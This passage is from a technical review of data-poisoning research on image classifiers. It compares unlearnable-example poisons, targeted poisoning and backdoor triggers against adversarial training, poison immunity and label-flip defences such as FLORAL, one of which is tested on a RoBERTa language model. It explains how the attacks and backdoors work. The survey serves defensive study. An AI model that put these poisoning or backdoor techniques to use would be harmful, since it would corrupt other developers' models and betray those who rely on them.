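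Clean accuracy fell from 85.14% to 56.52%, and robust accuracy against a twenty-step attack fell from 51.71% to 0.57%. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was above 95%, so training appeared to have succeeded. The fixed pairing of classes was essential, since adversarial training remained effective when Wang and colleagues pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class instead.

Much of the damage comes from the size of the budget, though. Plain error-minimising noise at a budget of 32 already cut robust accuracy to 13.34%. And the effect on clean accuracy almost disappears when the defender catches up, as the appendix to the paper shows:

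| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

The results are consistent with the theorem, but this doesn't help the developer, because matching the attacker's budget produces a network that is right only about a third of the time, with or without poison. The best result in the last column is 67%, at half the attacker's budget. Visibility limits the attacker. Wang and colleagues show that their poisoned pictures remain recognisable, but a change of 32 is four times the usual limit and easier to spot.

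Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, kept the attacker's budget at 8 and considered defenders with 4 or less. Error-minimising noise fails against adversarial training because the defender's search raises the loss that the noise had lowered. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low even after the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|p\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_d}L(\theta,\,x+p+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

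Here $p$ is the poison added to a picture $x$, within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker expects the defender to make, within a budget $\varepsilon_d$. If $\varepsilon_d$ is at least as large as $\varepsilon$, the defender can choose $\delta=-p$ and restore the original picture. The loss then cannot fall below its value on clean data, so the poison does not stop the model from learning from the picture. Fu and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs the larger budget, which follows the theorem's reasoning from the attacker's side.

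With that advantage, the poison held clean accuracy to 48.16% against a defender's budget of 4, compared with 89.51% after training on clean data and 88.62% with ordinary error-minimising noise. But developers routinely crop and flip training pictures at random, and unless the attacker allows for this when making the noise, accuracy goes back up to 89.41%. The poison also had little effect on DenseNet-121, one of the five architectures tested, which reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% after training on clean data.

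A follow-up, *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), replaces the simulated adversarial search with random perturbations, which are faster to compute. It attributes the poison's resistance mostly to the network used to make the poison and less to the noise.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) make the same comparison of budgets for targeted poisoning in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*. They argue that poison can make an adversarially trained network mislabel a chosen, unaltered picture only if the attacker's budget is larger than the defender's. A smaller budget may be enough if the attacker can also alter the picture at test time. The theorem does not imply that a targeted attacker needs the larger budget, because it bounds an average and a targeted attacker needs only one mistake. To lower accuracy in general, Zhang and colleagues put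 a small visible sticker on every training picture, a change that a small per-pixel budget cannot cover.

### When part of the data is clean

The assumption that the poisoner controls every training picture is strong. It fits an organisation that releases its own data and wants to stop others from training on it, which is the case Tao and colleagues consider, but not an outsider who slips pictures into someone else's collection.

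The table shows results when a fifth of the pictures stay clean, and the last column shows results from training on that clean fifth alone. The defender's budget is 8 unless stated otherwise, and robust accuracy is measured against a twenty-step attack.

| Attack and measure | All clean | All poisoned | One fifth clean | Clean fifth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability attack, robust accuracy | 50.63 | 37.61 | 43.66 | 37.99 |
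| ADVIN, clean accuracy | 85.14 | 56.52 | 80.57 | 73.98 |
| ADVIN, robust accuracy | 51.71 | 0.57 | 37.92 | 35.15 |
| Fu and colleagues, clean accuracy, defender's budget 4 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 88.09 | 79.41 |
| Fu and colleagues, clean accuracy, defender's budget 2 | 92.37 | 30.69 | 82.98 | 83.37 |

ADVIN loses most of its effect on clean accuracy, and the poison of Fu and colleagues loses nearly all of its effect when the defender's budget is 4. In both cases the network does better when trained with the poisoned images than without them, so the poison has neither ruined the model nor made the images useless.

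In the last row, where the defender's budget is 2, the poisoned pictures add nothing to what the network learns from the clean ones. The poisoning therefore keeps those pictures from being useful, but it does not break the model, which still reaches 83%.

The stability attack weakens more slowly as the poisoned share of the data falls. Robust accuracy is 46.98% when 60% of the data is poisoned and 49.20% when 40% is, compared with 50.63% for clean data. This makes it the most worrying of these attacks for a developer who mixes data from several sources, although the loss at those rates is only a few percentage points. Wen and colleagues report that entangled features also work when only part of the data is poisoned.

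The share of a class that is poisoned may also matter more than the share of the whole dataset. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* tests nine poisons on CIFAR-10, applying each only to the planes, which make up a tenth of the dataset. With every poison, accuracy on planes fell from 95.9% to 4% or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed around 95%. Similarly, a person who alters every photograph of themselves before posting it poisons a tiny share of the dataset but all of one class. However, these networks had standard training, and adversarial training might have prevented the drop.

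### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

On CIFAR-10, people who train on poisoned pictures still have the advantage over those who poison them, but adversarial training is no longer always their best method. The evidence comes mainly from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, published in March 2026, which introduces a poison called MI-UE. MI-UE changes the pictures so that a network represents all members of a class almost identically. The representation then carries less information about the clean picture, and the paper finds that poisons that remove more of this information tend to do more damage.

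The table gives clean accuracy under the poisons built to resist adversarial training, all with an attacker's budget of 8. The column headings are the defender's budgets, where 0 means standard training.

| Training data | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| Stable unlearnable examples | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
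| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

Robust and stable unlearnable examples have no effect once the budgets match, as the argument of Fu and colleagues predicts. MI-UE reduces standard training to chance level and still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at a matched budget, where the theorem applies. Among the training budgets listed, 8 is the best against MI-UE and the worst against entangled features, so no single budget suits both.

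Some other defences do better against MI-UE. Saving the pictures as low-quality JPEG files discards fine detail, and much of the poison with it. At quality 20, a network trained on the compressed MI-UE pictures reached 85.26% accuracy, compared with 86.57% for clean pictures compressed the same way. The same treatment brought accuracy above 81% for all seven poisons in the comparison. Three defences designed for unlearnable examples reached between 84% and 86% against MI-UE, but two others reached only 67% and 19%. Even the best result is about 8 points below what standard training achieves on clean pictures.

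Some new poisons do little against adversarial training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) generates its noise quickly with simple linear classifiers, and calls adversarial training a strong countermeasure to nearly all unlearnable examples. With a defender's budget of 8, its own poison lowers accuracy only from 80.59% to 79.25%. The paper still counts this as a practical victory, because adversarial training requires a lot of extra computing and does not recover all the accuracy. That claim is weaker if a trainer can instead recover most of the accuracy by compressing the images, which takes almost no computing.

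The trainer also benefits from acting after the poisoner. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* points out that nobody can revise poisoned images once they are public. Anyone who has saved a copy can try new defences on it as they appear.

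## Training against simulated poisoning attacks

Ordinary adversarial training simulates attacks on the training pictures, but a targeted poisoner wants the network to misclassify a picture outside the training set. For example, the poisoner might alter cat photographs so that the trained network labels a particular dog "cat". Geiping and colleagues therefore developed poison immunity, which simulates a small targeted attack in every batch (the group of pictures used for a single update of the weights) and then trains the network to classify the attacked pictures correctly.

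### From the attack to the defence

In a targeted attack, the poisoned pictures $x_p$ lead to weights $\theta(x_p)$ with a low loss on the false label $y_t$ for the target $x_t$. Suppose the defender can also change the training pictures, by an amount $\Delta$ from an allowed set $S$. The defender then wants that loss to be high:

$$\max_{\Delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)}\Big[\min_{x_p}L\big(\theta(x_p+\Delta),\,x_t,\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

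In the formula, the minimum represents the attack and the maximum represents the defence. Both sides alter the same pictures, so the defender can use any algorithm that attackers have devised for the inner problem. A defender who knew the target could work out the poison and cancel it. Only the attacker knows the target, so the formula averages over stand-in targets from the training data.

The method follows this formula loosely. Finding $\theta(x_p)$ would mean training a new network for every candidate poison, so the defender uses the current weights instead. The defender then changes the weights to lower the loss on each target's true label, without computing $\Delta$. Geiping and colleagues treat lowering this loss as equivalent to raising the loss on the false label.

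The main attack they simulate is gradient matching, which looks for poisoned pictures that minimise

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_t,y_t),\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_{p,i},y_{p,i})\Big)$$

The first gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the network to call the dog a cat. The second describes how they will change when the network trains on the altered cat images with their correct labels. If the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1, and ordinary training on the cat images has the effect the attacker wants.

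With a batch of 128 pictures, one training step goes like this:

1. Put each picture into the poison part with probability $s$, and otherwise into the target part. If $s$ is 0.75, about 96 pictures become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. Find the most common label in the poison part, say "cat", and use it as the false label for the targets. Real attackers also take their poisons from the class they want the target to end up in.
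3. Alter the poison pictures for five steps, so that training on them would push the targets towards "cat".
4. Put the two parts back together with their original labels, and make an ordinary update to the weights.

The real attack originally took 250 steps. The defender needs only five, partly because the simulated attack runs on the network being trained, while a real attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute network.

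The split probability $s$ sets the strength of the simulated attack. A higher $s$ gives the attack more pictures to alter and fewer targets to move. It also leaves fewer unaltered pictures in each batch, which lowers clean accuracy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, usually with 20 trials per attack. Each trial had its own random target, false class and set of images to poison. The targeted attackers altered 1% of the training data, usually with a budget of 16.

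Some networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data. Others started from a network that had already gone through the defence, and retrained either all of it (fine-tuning) or only its last layer (transfer). Besides gradient matching and feature collision, the tests included these attacks:

- MetaPoison simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poison to influence them.
- Bullseye Polytope places the poisons' representations all around the target's, so that the target lies at their centre.
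- The hidden-trigger backdoor alters 5% of the training pictures so that their representations resemble those of pictures with a trigger, although the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with $s$ at 0.75 for the targeted attacks.

| Attack | Training | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
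|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Feature collision | Transfer | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

A defender does not know which attack to expect, so the last column matters most in practice. Simulating gradient matching protected against every other attack in the table, and it worked much better against the hidden-trigger attack than simulating that attack itself. Protection was weakest against Convex Polytope (an older relative of Bullseye Polytope), which still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%.

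These percentages are imprecise because they come from so few trials. A success rate of 10% in 20 trials means two successes, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Even an attack that fails in all 20 trials could be a real threat, since one that works 14% of the time would produce that result about 5% of the time. The MetaPoison results come from only ten poisoned datasets. The error bars for Convex Polytope also correspond to about ten trials, which would mean that successes fell from nine to four.

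The choice of targets adds to the uncertainty. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of planes, using each of the nine other classes as the false label and eight runs per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack succeeded every time in 58.67% of combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. The easiest targets were pictures that networks had trouble classifying consistently during clean training. Geiping and colleagues used the same 20 trials with and without the defence, so their comparison is fair. But an average over 20 random targets is weak evidence of how well the defence protects the most vulnerable ones, which an attacker with a free choice would pick.

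### Protection and accuracy in later tests

Two later papers re-tested the method while proposing rival defences. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used 100 public datasets that the inventors of gradient matching had poisoned with a budget of 8, plus 20 new ones with a budget of 16. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) used 20 datasets with a budget of 16 and trained for 80 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 40. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

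| Test | No defence | $s=0.25$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer, budget 16 (Geiping and colleagues) | 100 / 91.97 | 90 / 91.24 | 70 / 89.83 | 10 / 88.64 |
| Gradient matching, budget 8 (Yang and colleagues) | 25 / 92.48 | 4 / 91.48 | 1 / 90.67 | 0 / 87.97 |
| Gradient matching, budget 16 (Yang and colleagues) | 90 / 92.01 | 35 / 91.21 | 10 / 90.58 | 0 / 87.97 |
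| Gradient matching, budget 16, 80 epochs (*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*) | 75 / 93.50 | 15 / 93.27 | 10 / 92.83 | 0 / 91.29 |

The re-tests confirm the main result. Gradient matching never succeeded in them at $s=0.75$, and the 100 datasets are stronger evidence than the original 20 trials, although the attack was weaker. The best setting depends on the attack. Against gradient matching with a budget of 8, a developer could choose $s=0.5$ and lose less than two points of accuracy, but Bullseye Polytope would succeed 70% of the time at that setting.

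Ordinary adversarial training, which simulates test-time attacks, gave a worse combination of protection and accuracy in both kinds of test than training that simulates the poisoner's actual aim. Against Bullseye Polytope in transfer, it cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but accuracy was only 77.80%. In the 80-epoch test, it kept accuracy at 92%, but gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time.

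Filters compare better with adversarial training. In the Bullseye Polytope test, two of them stopped the attack completely and kept accuracy above 91%. One groups pictures by the activity they cause in the network, and the other looks for unusual directions in their representations. Geiping and colleagues point out that this setting favours filters because hundreds of poisons cluster around one target. The second filter was also given the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know. When networks were trained from scratch on the 100 datasets, gradient matching still succeeded 9% and 17% of the time against the same two filters.

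The results are less encouraging on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Yang and colleagues found that poison immunity with $s$ at 0.5 stopped Bullseye Polytope, which had succeeded on four of ten datasets without a defence, but accuracy fell from 61.80% to 53.54%. Their own method, which drops training pictures whose gradients resemble no others in their class, gave the same protection at 57.50% accuracy. The method in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* adds noise to the training pictures. In the 80-epoch test, its best version also reduced the success rate to zero, with 91.52% accuracy and far less computing time.

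*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent alternative, returns to filtering. It requires an expert to first identify a few clean and a few poisoned training pictures. The filter then uses a separately trained network to compare every other picture with these examples, and discards those that are more similar to the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisons from feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Attack success stayed at or below 5%, and the filter discarded less than 2% of the data. Poison immunity needs no verified examples, which is an advantage for a developer who does not know whether an attack has taken place.

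### What happens to the poisons inside the network

Geiping and colleagues plotted the representations of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons and of clean pictures from the poison class and the target's class. In the undefended network, the poisons clustered around the target but kept their own label, so the network gave the target that label too.

In the defended network, the poisons no longer clustered tightly around the target. The network also assigned those that did come close to the target's class, despite their training labels. For example, it treated an altered cat near the target dog as a mislabeled dog. The attack works only if the network instead assigns the target to the poisons' class.

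Gradient matching works differently in these plots. The poisons cluster on the side of their own class farthest from the target, and training on them shifts the class boundary until the target is on the wrong side. In the defended network, the boundary hardly moves. The plots show individual attacks, so they illustrate a plausible mechanism but don't measure how often it operates.

### Attackers who know the defence

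Poison made for one training routine often fails when the victim uses another, even if only the learning rate differs. A defence can therefore look strong just because the attacker did not prepare for it. To avoid this, Geiping and colleagues let the attackers adapt wherever possible. For training from scratch, the attacker first trained a network with the same defence and settings, then made the poison on that network. For fine-tuning and transfer, the attacker had the exact defended network that the victim would start from. The 0% for gradient matching was measured against an adaptive attacker. The MetaPoison attack could not adapt because its datasets were downloaded ready-made.

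In another test, the attacker ran the defence's own simulated attacks while making the poison. This weakened the attack, because the extra changes made the attacker's optimisation too difficult. Ordinary adversarial training was easier to get around this way. An attacker could defeat it by adding adversarial noise while making the poison when the defender's budget was small, but the noise helped only if that budget was below the attacker's.

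These are good tests, but the defence's developers designed them. Defences against test-time attacks have often failed once outsiders tried to break them. The later re-tests do not show whether this defence would withstand such an attempt, because the poison in the 100 public datasets was made without knowledge of the defence.

Geiping and colleagues also tested gradient matching at higher poison rates. At 1%, the attack already works well on an undefended network. At 10%, the attacker has altered all 5,000 pictures of one class to change the answer for one target. The attack's success against the defended network rose roughly with the logarithm of the poison rate, but the defence still reduced it. A filter would struggle at such rates because few clean pictures of that class would be left for comparison.

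### Visible patches

The method did less well against visible triggers. Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch, either a random coloured checkerboard or a Firefox logo, in the lower right corner of 5% of the training pictures. They added the same patch to 1,000 test pictures and counted how many received the attacker's label.

A small per-pixel budget does not cover such a patch, so the defender has to simulate patches. The natural approach is to search for the most harmful patch, as adversarial training does with small perturbations. Geiping and colleagues compared this search with pasting in patches of random noise or pieces of other pictures from the same batch. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

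| Patches in the simulated attack | Checkerboard trigger | Firefox logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Random noise | 29.8 | 66.1 |
| Random noise, larger patches | 33.9 | 54.5 |
| Optimised to be harmful | 62.7 | 79.9 |
| Pieces of other pictures | 25.8 | 25.6 |

Searching for the worst patch barely helped and took about six hours, while using pieces of other pictures took 17 minutes. Geiping and colleagues suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong goal for designing a patch, or that the search should also have chosen the patch's position and shape. Random noise helped mainly against the checkerboard trigger, which is itself random noise. Pieces of other pictures helped against both triggers and kept clean accuracy above 91%, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The three filters in the comparison did not help, and attacks against them succeeded 68% to 87%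 of the time.

Pasting pieces of one training picture into another, and adjusting the label to match, is an existing technique known as CutMix. Developers normally use it to improve accuracy. Geiping and colleagues show that two similar techniques are also special cases of their method:

- Mixup blends pairs of pictures. It corresponds to simulating an attacker who lays a faint copy of the target over each poison, like a watermark.
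- Cutout covers part of a picture with a grey square. It corresponds to simulating an attacker whose patch is plain grey.

This explains why such simple techniques can offer some protection against poisoning. It also suggests that the protection is limited, since each technique simulates only one crude attack. The clean-label backdoor in *Silent Killer* (2023) still succeeded 94.24% of the time against a network trained with mixup. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), poisons made with an image generator also remained highly successful against mixup and several other defences.

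### Flipped labels

After each simulated attack, poison immunity trains the network on the labels in the dataset, so if an attacker has relabelled a dog as a cat, the network learns to call it a cat. Ordinary adversarial training has the same weakness. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a method that instead simulates an attacker who changes labels and leaves the inputs alone.

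Bal and colleagues give three reasons against using the usual adversarial training formula, which would flip the labels that raise the loss the most and then train the model to lower that loss. First, the attacker wants mistakes on new data, and a high training loss is only a rough stand-in for them. Second, the flips that raise the loss most are also the most conspicuous, such as labeling an unmistakable cat "dog", and the models they use already resist such outliers. Third, searching through all possible sets of flips takes far too long.

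FLORAL uses a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Only some of the training examples, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. Training gives each example $x_i$ a weight $\lambda_i$, which is zero for the rest and largest for the most influential. With labels of +1 and −1, FLORAL solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\frac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\,k(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C,\;\;\sum_i\tilde y_i\lambda_i=0$$

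$k$ measures how similar two examples are, $C$ limits the influence of any one example, and $\tilde y$ are the labels after the simulated attacker's flips. The attacker flips the labels of examples with large weights because these affect the boundary most. Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The model's weights are set first, and the attacker then chooses the flips. The two players also have different objectives, whereas in ordinary adversarial training one raises the same loss that the other lowers.

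Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their current weights and take the top $B$.
2. Flip the labels of $k$ of these, chosen at random. In the experiments, $B$ was twice $k$.
3. Adjust the weights with one gradient step, using the flipped labels.
4. Move the weights back to the nearest values that meet the constraints.

The next round starts again from the original labels. On clean data, changing which labels are flipped each round keeps the boundary from depending too much on any single label. On poisoned data, a flip can also correct a label that the real attacker had changed. In tests on a small artificial dataset, the simulated attacker restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels. Bal and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the weights converge if they start close to a solution of the game. The proof does not show that the resulting classifier is accurate,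 and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on correctly labelled test data. Moon is the artificial dataset, with two classes of points in a plane. The MNIST task is to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and the IMDB task is to label film reviews positive or negative. For IMDB, the "standard network" is the language model RoBERTa, and both SVMs work on the numerical representations it produces.

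| Data and share of labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| MNIST, none | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| MNIST, 10% | 97.8 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| MNIST, 25% | 83.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 | – |
| IMDB, 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 | – |

Training on perturbed inputs did not reliably protect against false labels. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the standard one when 10% of the labels were flipped, and about a point better when 25% were. The comparison on Moon is less informative because the network trained with a perturbation budget of only about 0.03, on coordinates that run from −2.5 to 2.5.

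FLORAL helped on MNIST, where it beat a plain SVM by almost 6 points with 10% of the labels flipped and by almost 9 with 25%. But that attack chose its flips by the same rule that FLORAL simulates in training, which is the most favourable case for FLORAL. On the film reviews, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by 9 points when 40% of the labels were false, but a plain SVM on the same representations scored within about half a point of FLORAL. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from replacing RoBERTa's final layer with an SVM. If the representations came from a RoBERTa trained on clean labels, both SVMs also had an advantage that a real victim of poisoning would lack.

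Bal and colleagues also used the Moon dataset to test three label attacks from earlier research. With a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL beat a plain SVM under all three, by about 1, 8 and 10 points. Under one attack with 10% of the labels flipped, however, a method that relabels examples to agree with their neighbours reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for FLORAL.

None of these attackers designed their flips to defeat FLORAL, so the evidence for it is weaker in this respect than the evidence for poison immunity. The defender must also decide how many labels to flip in each round. On Moon, few flips worked best when the data was clean, and many worked best when it was heavily poisoned. The main results use the best setting for each case, but a developer would have to choose without knowing how many labels were false.

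## Why adversarial training removes some backdoor triggers and strengthens others

Adversarial training has strengthened some backdoors and almost removed others. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained networks on three image datasets and found that the adversarially trained network was easier to backdoor than the ordinary one on each. Gao and colleagues later used another form of adversarial training to cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 3%. These results are compatible because the outcome depends on whether the defender's search can make changes that break up the trigger.

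### When a robust network relies on the sticker

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of some training pictures of one class and left their labels correct. The sticker measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the chosen class. At test time, the attacker added the same sticker to pictures of other classes. This attack is weak by design, because a network can learn the class well without the sticker.

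The defender's budget was 8 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
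| ImageNet, standard | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features each network uses. They plotted how strongly each pixel affects a prediction and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise. A sticker is such a feature, and in the poisoned data it always appears with the same label.

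Suppose a cat photograph has a black-and-white sticker and the correct label. An ordinary network can fit the photograph using many fragile details of the fur, so it gains little from the sticker. Adversarial training reverses those details at every step, but with a budget of 8 it can only raise the sticker's black pixels from 0 to 8 and lower its white ones from 255 to 247. The sticker therefore still reliably indicates a cat after many other features have stopped doing so.

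This also makes much weaker attacks practical. On CIFAR-10, with the poison rate cut to 1%, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time against the ordinary network and 88.9% against the adversarially trained one. The figures were 31.1% and 69.8% with a single-pixel sticker, 31.4% and 95.1% with the sticker in a random corner, and 33.5% and 72.4% with a less conspicuous trigger that set the blue channel to zero in a small area. Weng and colleagues call this last trigger non-robust because people hardly notice it, but it can change a blue value by as much as 255, far beyond the defender's budget.

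The network's design evidently affects the attack's success rate too, since robustness to adversarial examples does not explain every result. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth the network's internal representations raised the attack's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6% without adversarial training, while robust accuracy stayed at zero. On MNIST, a network with both these layers and adversarial training reached 90.6% robust accuracy, yet the attack succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

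The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* recommended the narrower claim that robust networks use different features from ordinary ones and therefore learn triggers that are consistent with the label more readily. This claim fits the evidence better, because the paper's main experiments all used correctly labelled poison and later experiments found triggers that adversarial training suppresses.

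### The changes a search can make

Gao and colleagues put a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all from the target class. With a per-pixel budget, the attack's success rate at first rose with the defender's budget, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments. It was 100% at a budget of 12, where clean accuracy had already dropped to about 80%. At a budget of 16, the attack almost always failed, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

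The reason for this sudden drop is unclear, since black and white pixels that start 255 apart would still be 223 apart after the search. A budget of 16 may also be too small against a heavier attack, such as the one in Weng and colleagues' main experiment, which poisoned ten times as many pictures.

Spatial adversarial training, in which the search moves pixels by small distances instead of changing their values directly, worked much better. With the smallest movement budget they tried, Gao and colleagues reduced the checkerboard's success rate to 3.03% and kept clean accuracy at 84.21%. They suggest that small movements easily distort the trigger. For example, shifting a checkerboard sideways by half a pixel turns it grey, because each pixel inside it becomes the average of a black and a white neighbour. The same shift hardly changes a cat's ear in a larger photograph, because the ear is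 many pixels wide.

The opposite holds for triggers that cover the whole picture. In a blended attack, the attacker lays a faint image, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, over each poisoned picture. At 10% opacity, a pixel value of 120 under a cartoon value of 200 becomes 128. A per-pixel search with a budget of 8 can undo that change, whereas the small pixel shifts in spatial training leave most of the cartoon in place. Spatial training lowered the attack's success rate only to about 80%, while per-pixel training with a budget of 4 lowered it to 4.56%.

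Random changes of the same kind offer far less protection, as the table shows for settings with similar clean accuracy.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, standard training | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Checkerboard, random movements | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Checkerboard, spatial adversarial training | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Blended cartoon, standard training | 94.50 | 98.47 |
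| Blended cartoon, random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |
| Blended cartoon, per-pixel adversarial training | 87.17 | 4.56 |

Adversarial training protects against a backdoor only if its search for perturbations can disrupt the trigger. For example, an attacker might add a trigger to an image of a stop sign and label it "speed limit". If the search can erase the trigger, the network trains on what looks like an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label. The network is unlikely to learn that label, because thousands of correctly labelled stop signs contradict it. If the search cannot erase the trigger, as with a large sticker, adversarial training reinforces the attacker's label.

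The same condition explains why poison immunity, a defence by Geiping and colleagues, protected better when its simulated patches resembled the attacker's. It also means a defence designed for images does not carry over directly to text, where a trigger may be a whole word.

### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A defender does not usually know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial perturbations with per-pixel ones at a budget of 2 and tested this against seven versions of four attacks. For the patch attacks on CIFAR-10, they raised the poison rate to 1%, and for the plain patches they now used false labels as well. The table gives averages over the seven versions, with clean accuracy first and attack success second.

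| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41 / 97.24 | 75.89 / 97.85 |
| Combined adversarial training | 81.60 / 2.44 | 56.18 / 5.46 |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20 / 7.77 | 61.80 / 20.80 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48 / 61.16 | 64.32 / 45.09 |

Neural attention distillation repairs a trained network with a small set of clean images. Anti-backdoor learning looks for suspicious images early in training and then makes the network unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of some attacks to zero but left others above 90%. No attack succeeded more than 6% of the time against the combined method.

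The combined method needs no clean data, but it lowers accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 20 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A developer who has clean data might prefer distillation on CIFAR-10, where it keeps nearly 7 points more accuracy than the combined method, though attacks succeed somewhat more often. The combined method is also less reliable on CIFAR-100, where attacks using a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

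Both kinds of perturbation are necessary, because per-pixel training alone did not stop the patches and spatial training alone did not stop the blended attack. Replacing the spatial perturbations with "perceptual" ones, which limit how much a network's internal representation of an image changes, made the patches effective again.

The patches in these tests were at most 3 by 3 pixels, and most had a pattern that small movements can scramble. Moving pixels by a fraction of a pixel's width would do little to a large sticker of one colour, so the results do not show that spatial training stops patches in general.

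Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which makes small changes to 1% of the training pictures so that a network trained adversarially on them will respond to a chosen trigger. With changes of up to 16 per pixel, it succeeded 48.68% of the time against standard training but only 2.49% of the time against per-pixel adversarial training with a budget of 8. This is weak evidence of security, because an ordinary checkerboard trigger does far better against per-pixel training and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the adaptive attack may have failed because its optimisation problem is so difficult. They did not run the adaptive attack against the combined method.

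### Spare capacity and the loss that reveals a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, developed a theory of when backdoors are possible and when adversarial training can expose them. They consider two classes, +1 and −1, and an attacker who adds a trigger to examples of one class and labels them as the other. The trigger must not change an example's true class, just as a sticker does not turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

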